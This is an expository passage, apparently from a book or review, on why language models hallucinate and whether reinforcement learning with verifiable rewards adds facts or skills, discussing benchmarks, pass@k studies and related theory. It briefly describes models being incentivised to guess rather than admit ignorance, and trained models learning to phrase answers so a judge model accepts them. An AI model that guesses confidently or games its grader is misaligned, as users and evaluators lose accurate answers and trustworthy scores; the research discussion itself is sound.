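Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts, and that the number to expect depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one mention were removed at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text didn't give that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of the birthday mentions in further text of the same kind would concern people whose birthdays the model had never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

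For those people the model can only guess, and 364 guesses in 365 will be wrong. If people come up in questions as often as they do in the text, and the model always gives a date, it gets about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of the birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − small corrections

The corrections cover lucky guesses, the limited size of the sample and any mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its data.

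The bound covers errors about facts that are missing from the training text, and the facts seen once serve to estimate how many are missing. A model with a perfect memory would get all 20 million birthdays it saw once right, but would still be wrong about the people it had never seen. Real models also fail to retain much of what they saw once, so their error rate should be higher than the bound.

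Despite the bound, a model could avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" about obscure people. But a base model imitates its training text, where a sentence that begins with a name and "was born on" nearly always continues with a date. Later training can teach a model to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this, because they give no points for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with one chance in 365 raises the expected score. They want tests to state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

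### Knowing more and guessing less

AA-Omniscience, a test from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. In October 2026 the firm replaced it with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

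The test reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and also a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, not how often it lacks the right one. A net score adds points for right answers and subtracts points for wrong ones. These results from autumn 2026 use the new questions. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the same page, and those for Google's two models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

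| Model (effort setting) | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | about 50% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model tested, but its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%, compared with 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy and has a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The two most accurate models are therefore among the most likely to guess when they lack the answer. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can store few facts but usually declines to answer when it lacks one.

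The rate can also change without much change in knowledge. Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, although both settings use the same parameters. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's rate on the same set was 15%, but its accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

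Accuracy is the relevant measure of what text can teach. Comparing rates also puts more knowledgeable models at a slight disadvantage, because the questions they miss tend to be harder than the ones a weaker model misses. Models' guesses are not always random. *RPDR* (2026) notes that models tend to confuse a rare fact with a better-known one, which can make the wrong answer sound plausible.

### Facts later than the training text

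Every model's training data ends at some date, called its cutoff. A model can calculate when a solar eclipse will occur after the cutoff from the known motions of the Earth and Moon, but it can only guess who won a later election, though its knowledge of politics may make the guess a good one. The data also probably contains less about the last months before the cutoff, since people go on writing about an event for years.

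Developers can train the model further on newer text or give it a search tool. With a search tool, the model writes a query, a program runs the search, and the text of the results goes into the model's input alongside the user's question. The model then predicts its answer from the combined input. The search doesn't change the model's parameters, so the fact won't be available in a later conversation without the search results. In terms of the data-processing inequality, the results are a new channel from the world to the answer.

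Search helps with rare facts as well as recent ones, because a single document in the input can supply a fact that a model may need hundreds of documents to learn in pre-training. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made their models depend much less on how often a fact appeared in training. Some dependence remained because the retrieval systems did a little worse on rarer facts.

A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, short for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that has never come across the protocol may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead, and then even accurate results will be about the wrong thing.

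## Whether reinforcement learning adds facts or retrieves stored ones

A model sometimes fails to produce a fact that is stored in its parameters. If it answers more factual questions correctly after reinforcement learning, it may have become better at retrieving stored facts without learning new ones.

### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, which are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured how often each model ranked correct answers above wrong ones, first by the probabilities in its output and then with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal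 activity whether an answer is right. They trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the answers from its training.

The probe's rankings were better by 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. For example, Google's Gemma 2 usually gave BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. It never produced "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked that answer first. The example isn't ideal, since the question itself contains the word "Volvo". A model that never gives these answers does not know them, even if it stores them.

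Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated how often larger models fail to recall facts they have stored. They tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after seeing the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as recalled only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, including two that asked for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models at the time, stored 95–98% of the facts. The models failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered directly, and 11–12% when they could reason first.

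Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it stored, against 84.6% of the popular ones. In large models, then, a fact's frequency may now affect recall more than storage. The gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two prompts, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Facts on Wikipedia are also better known than most.

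### Rewarding correct answers

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether reinforcement learning can improve recall. They used GRPO to train models from three families on factual questions, which the models had to answer briefly, without a search tool or reasoning first. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the answer key and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers removed every test question they found that covered the same fact as a training question, so that the rewards could not teach the test answers.

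| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The average relative gain across these twelve results is about 27%. There was no real gain on SimpleQA, whose questions the models could hardly ever answer before training. On Natural Questions, fine-tuning Llama on the correct answers to the same training questions left it at 29.5%, and voting among 32 sampled answers did little for any of the models. Reinforcement learning also raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.6% to 49.6%. Training on one set of questions usually improved results on the others too, except where SimpleQA was involved.

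Some of the measured gain may come from wording. Human graders accepted 56 of 100 answers from before training and 64 of 100 from after. The judge model accepted 45 and 59 of the same answers. The improvement was 8 points by the human grades and 14 by the judge's, because the judge rejected fewer correct answers after training. The samples are too small for a precise correction, but they suggest that the models learned both to recall more and to phrase answers in a way the judge would accept.

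### Why rare successes matter

To find out which failures the training repaired, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each Natural Questions test question before training. They then looked at the questions for which the original model's most probable answer was wrong. The trained model correctly answered 6–13% of these questions if the correct answer had never appeared in the samples, about 52% if it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% if it had appeared 65 times or more.

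The trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32. At 256 attempts, most of the difference had disappeared. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time and training raises this to 60%. A single attempt is now 60 times as likely to succeed, but the original model already had a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%, chance of answering correctly at least once in 256 attempts, so training can raise that chance by at most 8 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly moves probability toward answers the model could already produce. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true in mathematics and code.

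The most useful training questions were those the models had seemed unable to answer. About 18% of the training questions received no correct answer in 128 samples, and training on these alone recovered about 83% of the full gain. An equally large set of questions answered correctly 3 to 64 times recovered 70%, and a set answered correctly at least 65 times recovered 31%. These figures add up to far more than 100% because the gains overlap; training on each set apparently produces much of the same general improvement.

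The training schedule helps explain this result. Each question got five rollouts in each of eight passes through the data, or 40 attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.5% has about an even chance of never appearing in 128 samples, but it also has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 40 rollouts, and that chance rises as the model improves. When the answer does appear, GRPO rewards it heavily, giving a single correct rollout in a group of five an advantage of +2, compared with +0.5 for each correct rollout when four are correct.

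### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Letting a model reason before it answers can also bring out stored facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The parameters are the same in both modes, so reasoning cannot add facts to them. It can only help the model find a fact, infer it or guess better. Reasoning raised pass@k on every test, and the advantage persisted or grew as the number of samples rose to 100, unlike the advantage Yang and colleagues found from training. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

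Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The content of the reasoning also matters. The model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but could after listing the first nine. In general, facts taken from the model's own reasoning helped it more than meaningless text of similar length, even after the researchers removed statements that gave away the answer.

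Recalling facts this way can also lead the model to wrong answers. On the same test, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact the researchers could check in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, argue that models trained to reason have learned to search the knowledge they store. For example, they asked models what medical code 57.95 means. The reasoning model works down from the chapter to the range 57.0–57.99 and then to the code itself, which stands for replacing a urinary catheter. On such questions, DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without the reasoning training,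 by 23.7 points. Prompting both models to work through the code hierarchy cut the gap to 7.5 points, so V3 must have had much of the necessary information already.

The two models may differ in more than reinforcement learning, and a code's position gives clues to its meaning, so some of this is inference. *Thinking to Recall* and this comparison also do not explain Yang and colleagues' result, because the models in that study gave no reasoning. Training seems to be able to make direct recall easier and also teach a model to search its memory. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models do not search their memory as well as they could, and that RLVR can improve their search.

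### Stored facts and lucky guesses

Yang and colleagues conclude that the training did not add the facts in the test and that the model had already stored them. The first claim is well supported, because they removed test questions that shared a fact with the training set. The second is less certain, because an answer that appears once in 256 samples may be a guess.

If the answer to a question is one of the 50 US states, a model that guesses states at random will name the right one within 256 attempts more than 99% of the time. For a year within a known century, the figure is 92%. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) suspected that common answers explain some of the success of repeated sampling. They tested this with a list of answers ordered by how often each appeared in the training set. For some models, going down the list beat repeated sampling.

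Reinforcement learning could improve a model's guesses in a similar way. Yang and colleagues kept test questions that shared an answer with a training question but asked about a different person or thing, so a model could have learned which answers are common in training. Fine-tuning on the correct answers should also teach this, but it did not improve Llama on Natural Questions, which is good evidence against better guessing as the main explanation there. The evidence is much weaker on PopQA, where the same fine-tuning brought Qwen to 22.1%, almost the same as the 22.3% it reached through reinforcement learning.

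To tell whether a model is retrieving stored facts or guessing luckily, researchers need to compare its results with those for facts it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues made this comparison for reasoning. Among facts that models could not recall directly, reasoning recovered 40–65% of those the models had stored but only 5–20% of the others. This suggests that reasoning helps mostly by retrieving stored facts and partly through inference and guessing.

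Zhang and colleagues came closer to such a test for reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions it could not answer, about facts that seemed to be absent from pre-training text. They then tested it on other questions it had failed to answer, about facts that were common in such text. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1%, while fine-tuning on the same training facts raised it to only 1%. The training and test questions covered different kinds of relation, so learning common answers would probably not have helped much. If the training facts really were absent, the model could have earned its rewards only by guessing or inference, yet it became better at recalling other facts. However, the researchers used public text to estimate what the model had seen, and they did not report the gain on rare facts left out of training.

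A cleaner experiment would start with invented people, like the ones in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Researchers would put half the biographies into the pre-training text and leave out the other half, then train the model with reinforcement learning on questions about a separate group of people. If accuracy rose only for the people in the text, the model would be retrieving stored facts, but if it rose equally for both halves, the model would be guessing better. Birthdays would suit this test well because they are hard to guess.

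An easier way to test an existing model is to replace the name in a question with an invented one. If the model gives the original answer just as often, that answer isn't evidence that it has stored the fact.

### Facts from the answer key and falsehoods from the model

Reinforcement learning can teach a model a new fact that the answer key contains only if the model guesses it first. With 40 rollouts per person, a model that guessed birthdays at random would guess the right date at least once for only about 10% of people.

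Hou, An and colleagues (2026) studied facts that are harder to guess in *From Memorization to Absorption*. They gave a small Qwen model some ordinary fine-tuning on documents about unfamiliar subjects, then tried reinforcement learning. With plain GRPO, the model answered only 1.8% of the test questions. It scored 35.1% when they instead added the correct answer to each group of rollouts and trained the model directly toward it. The second method works because it shows the model the answer, as training text would.

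Reinforcement learning can also teach a model false statements that it made up, because a correct final answer earns credit for the whole rollout, including any mistakes. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that correctly names Mount Everest after first placing it in Arizona. They trained six open models on factual questions and tracked false statements from rollouts with correct answers. On multiple-choice questions, the models' tendency to pick these statements rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. The models remembered statements they had retracted almost as strongly as the rest.

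## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills: evidence from repeated sampling

When Yang and colleagues rewarded models for recalling facts, most of the gain disappeared once the original models got 256 attempts at each question. Skills might behave differently, because a model could find a new method by chance, be rewarded for it and keep using it. If RLVR adds skills in this way, a trained model should solve problems that the original model fails however often it tries. Yue and colleagues tested this in April 2025 and found nearly the opposite.

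### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. For mathematics, they used Qwen base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Other researchers had trained these with GRPO on school-level word problems and harder competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. The six test sets ranged from school-level word problems to AIME. Yue and colleagues also tested two programming models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on geometry problems with diagrams. The programming and geometry models had been fine-tuned before RLVR, because reinforcement learning on those tasks tends to be unstable without fine-tuning.

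Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and drew each token only from the most probable tokens that together accounted for 95% of the probability. Each model attempted each problem up to 128, 256 or 1,024 times, depending on the test.

With one attempt per problem, the RLVR models scored higher than their base models on every benchmark. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME, two models with stronger RLVR training began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, which eventually overtook them too. The pattern was the same in programming and geometry.

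Yue and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others at several points during training.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts hardly moved. The next 300 steps raised the single-attempt score by 3.2 points but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts by 4.4. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same test, three finished slightly above the base model at k = 256, the best at 69.7%. Their claim that base models consistently do better at large k is a little too strong. In these runs, the range of solvable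 problems stayed about the same after short training and narrowed with longer training on the same problems.

RLVR also makes a model's attempts more alike, which reduces the benefit of making many of them. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

The models also solve mostly the same problems before and after training. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had missed.

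### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right once in 1,000 tries on average. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the answer to a given problem. The base models' success at large k could therefore be partly luck.

To check this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The pattern was similar on the remaining 18 of the 30 problems. They also read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems at school level and solved 24 of them at least once with valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the base model produced valid reasoning for five of six problems, excluding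 one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

These samples are small, and the readers were not strict. In one solution that the paper presents as correct, the base model works out how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so its final answer of 73 is right. The method is sound, but anyone checking the arithmetic would have marked the solution wrong.

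Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which scores the reasoning as well as the answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 1% of attempts but reasons correctly in only a tenth of those. Within 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of giving a right answer but only a 23% chance of giving one with correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues conclude that RLVR promotes correct reasoning, even though the verifier checks only answers. This is plausible because sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning, so it is rewarded more often.

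Their objection weakens the evidence from mathematics, especially AIME, much more than the evidence from programming. A model can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck, and the original models still caught up on programming problems.

### Whether the base model could have written the same solution

Solving the same problems does not require solving them the same way. To compare the reasoning itself, Yue and colleagues measured how well the base model predicted what the trained model wrote. For a problem x and a rollout of T tokens,

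perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where p is the base model's probability for each token. This is the pre-training loss, averaged over the rollout and put through an exponential, so a low value means that the base model finds the text easy to predict. The trained model's rollouts scored about as low as the most predictable of the base model's own. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model was already likely to produce such reasoning.

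The test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 rollouts from each model. It would also miss the most interesting case, a rollout that is ordinary except for one unexpected step, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. If that step is one token in a rollout of 1,000, and the base model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity is less than 1% higher than if the base model had been certain of that token.

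Distillation, in which a model trains on text written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Their method can therefore detect an expansion when one occurs, which makes the lack of one after RLVR more informative. The result also fits the view that skills come from text, although R1 itself had learned partly from trial and error.

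### What the Invisible Leash theorem proves

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, offered a theoretical reason for the pattern. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the base model writes rollout y in response to prompt x, and let π(y | x) be the same probability after RLVR. The support of a model, written supp, is the set of *correct* rollouts to which it gives a probability above zero. If the training uses standard on-policy updates, meaning that the model learns only from rollouts it has just sampled itself, then for every prompt x

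supp(π(· | x)) ⊆ supp(q(· | x))

If the base model gives a correct solution y* zero probability (q(y* | x) = 0), RLVR cannot discover y*, because a model cannot earn a reward for a rollout that it never samples. A corollary is that, as k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's.

However, this condition rarely holds in practice, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The last layer of a language model converts scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite text therefore also has a probability above zero, including the proof of any provable theorem. With unlimited attempts, both models would solve everything, so the corollary compares 100% with 100%. Drawing only from the top 95% does set some probabilities to zero, but Yue and colleagues used that rule for testing, not to describe what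 the model had learned.

What matters instead is effective support, the solutions that a model produces often enough to be found within a feasible number of samples. Wu and colleagues call it empirical support and suggest a cutoff such as 1 in 10,000. The boundary depends on the budget. If a model solves a problem in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, a batch of 128 attempts contains a success 12% of the time:

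1 − 0.999¹²⁸ ≈ 0.12

With 1,024 attempts, the figure is 64%. The same model can therefore seem unable to solve a problem in one paper and able to solve it in another. Even after 8,192 failures in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is no higher than about 1 in 2,700.

During training, a group of 16 rollouts rarely contains a solution of this kind. When one appears, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of about +3.9, which strongly reinforces a kind of solution the model almost never produced before.

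In a later version of the paper, Wu and colleagues calculate what an ideal update would do. If the base model solves a problem with probability c, the update that best trades reward against staying close to the base model raises this to

e^β · c / (1 − c + e^β · c)

where a larger β gives more weight to the reward. With c = 0.001 and e^β = 1,000, the new probability is 0.5. Every correct rollout becomes more probable by the same factor, so pass@k cannot fall at any k. RLVR can thus turn a solution that a model hardly ever finds into one that it finds every other time, and in the ideal case it loses nothing. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured must come from what real training does differently, such as learning from a few samples and changing parameters that many problems share.

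### Longer runs and more rollouts

One response to Yue and colleagues was that their models had not trained for long enough. Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia used a recipe called ProRL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. They reported clear gains at large k on some of the puzzles, on which the starting model had done very poorly.

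Wu and colleagues tested a ProRL model against its starting model with up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each of the others. Both models solved 2,400 of the 3,404 problems. The ProRL model alone solved 36, and the starting model alone solved 163. The other RLVR models they tested, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, also lost more solvable problems in total than they gained, though both numbers were small for the larger models.

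The results on logic puzzles were more favourable to ProRL. In one puzzle, the model must colour a 20-point network so that no two connected points share a colour. ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from close to zero to 88%, but the starting model reached 90% with 4,096 attempts, so this large gain was inside the effective support. On a puzzle called boxnet, the ProRL model was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, by 49% to 35%. On a third, which involves counting legs, the starting model was ahead by 40% to 30% at 1,024 attempts.

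Part of the gain on puzzles comes from formatting. The starting model often wrote a correct answer in a form that the verifier rejected, such as the wrong kind of fraction. Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and the checking to accept such answers before making these comparisons, so the remaining differences are more likely to reflect ability.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and continued its training with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16. Its mathematics scores started to rise again, while a model that continued with 16 rollouts got worse.

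Their explanation starts from what happens to correct answers that a group does not happen to contain. Probabilities must add up to one, so when an update raises the sampled correct answers, an unsampled answer can lose out even if it is right. In their simplified analysis of a single choice of token, a token with probability p contributes an expected

p² · (1 − p)ᴺ

to this unsampled part when there are N samples, which shrinks toward zero as N grows. A group of 512 contains the solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 about 40% of the time, whereas a group of 16 almost always misses it.

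Liu and colleagues also simulated a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. Some correct tokens became less probable during training with small groups of samples, but none did with very large groups. This suggests that too few samples cause some of the narrowing, which developers could then fix by using more computation. However, the simulation involves one token at a time, while a rollout is a chain of thousands. The rise in the real model's scores is not conclusive either, because scores also rise when a model becomes more reliable at what it could already do.

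### Practice at the edge of ability

More rollouts help only if at least one succeeds. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a training method around problems on which every rollout fails. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it did not solve in 256. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to these problems, and the student model trained briefly on the solutions before ordinary GRPO continued on problems of suitable difficulty.

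They did this with five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested the resulting models on two years of AIME and a set of 500 competition problems. On average, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

This is the largest expansion among these replies, but reinforcement learning did not produce it alone. The worked solutions were new training text, and distillation was already known to widen what a model can solve. Surprisingly, the expansion took only about 20 solutions per round. A few examples may be enough to raise a method's probability from practically zero to a level at which rollouts sometimes contain it, and training on rewards can then raise it further.

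### Gains on hard problems and losses on easy ones

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute the narrowing to primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on whatever it learned first. They began by pre-training a small network to classify handwritten digits, using data in which some digits were much more common than others. They then applied GRPO with a reward for naming the right digit. Pass@k fell when they applied GRPO to the common digits or to an even mixture. With the rare digits, it rose at first and then fell as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random parameters showed no such loss.

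In language models, they measured how far training had moved a model from its starting point. If the parameters change from θ₀ to θ and the change is small in its effects, a straight-line approximation should describe the new model well:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f₀ gives the starting model's scores for each possible next token, and ∇f₀ describes how those scores respond to small changes in the parameters. A model that fits this formula has mostly adjusted how it uses its existing features and has built few new ones. The KL divergence between the real model and the approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models fine-tuned on worked examples. These published models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the training method, but the difference is very large. It also fits Morris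 and colleagues' finding that changing 13 numbers can produce a useful gain.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 512 steps on different parts of a set of competition problems. This is how many test problems each version solved within 128 attempts:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
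| Easy and hard | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on easy problems caused the damage, which training on hard problems mostly avoided. But the gains from hard problems were tiny, and the one on MATH-500 was a single problem out of 500. The researchers had also left out training problems that stayed unsolved at the end of training, so the hard problems were not impossible ones.

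When training continued on hard problems up to 2,048 steps, pass@128 rose steadily on the test problems that the starting model had never solved. Overall pass@128 still fell, because the model was forgetting easier problems at the same time. On this account, ProRL did well on unfamiliar puzzles because the starting model had little to forget there, and results in mathematics look worse because base models have already seen so much of it.

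Some of the rise on "never solved" problems would occur without any training. A model with a 1 in 200 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 128 attempts 53% of the time, so it would probably solve many of these problems in a fresh batch of attempts. Chance cannot easily explain why the share kept rising as training went on, or why training on the full set of problems helped less.

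Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied the internal activity of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on school-level word problems, using 13 versions saved during its RLVR training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's reasoning, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers, and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from that activity. The classifiers scored between about 0.80 and 0.84 on these arithmetic mistakes across all 13 versions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier for telling early versions from late ones scored 0.93 when applied to the final answer and near chance when applied to the reasoning steps. So the training changed how the model delivered its answers, but apparently not how it represented errors in its reasoning.

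The model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, which differs from what Yue and colleagues found. That test used 128 problems, so the increase is about three problems. Wu and colleagues tested the same small OLMo model on six mathematics tests before and after RLVR. After RLVR, it solved 83 problems it hadn't solved before, but failed to solve 104 that it had.

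Bangera and Gupta take the high pass@256 as proof that the model had the knowledge before reinforcement learning. But their first saved version had already trained for 200 steps, which in Yue and colleagues' run was enough to produce most of the single-attempt gain. The internal test also covers only one kind of representation on one easy task. A model could learn to combine steps in a new way without getting any better at noticing a wrong sum.

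### Small models and short runs

All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used 8 billion or fewer. The runs were also short. Yue and colleagues' own run had 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, for a total of about 460,000 rollouts. DeepSeek's main run on its base model in 2025 used more than ten times as many, and Xiaomi's 2026 run generated about 460,000 every 19 steps. DeepSeek's run also raised single-attempt accuracy on AIME by far more than the 18 points that Yue and colleagues' run gained on its test problems.

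Reinforcement learning might add more skills at larger scale, or fewer. A larger base model succeeds at least occasionally on more problems, so training has more successes to reward, and a longer run can build new skills on earlier ones. But in the small models, longer training on a fixed set of problems made the narrowing worse. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually let a model surpass its base model, and suggested that agents that act over many turns might learn more than models that answer once. Outsiders cannot run the same comparison on the leading closed models because they lack access to the versions from before reinforcement learning.

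Even for small models, sampling more attempts does not show why an attempt succeeded. A base model may succeed once in 1,000 tries because it has a rare but real skill, because it guessed, or because its pre-training included a similar worked solution, and pass@k gives the same score in all three cases.

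## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills: experiments with controlled training data

Nobody can list everything missing from a web-sized training text, so it is hard to tell whether a model learned a skill from RLVR or from similar solutions in its pre-training text. Researchers can remove this doubt by writing the training text themselves or by inventing tasks that nobody has written about. These experiments use small models and tasks, so generalising from them is risky, but the researchers know much better what the models saw during training.

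### Practice just beyond the training text

For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. A program generated each problem by linking quantities in a network, so that later quantities depend on earlier ones, and then turning the network into a story about a zoo, a city's schools or a film festival.

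The problems in pre-training took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the pre-trained model could solve nearly all problems of this length, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. An attempt counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which made lucky guesses very unlikely.

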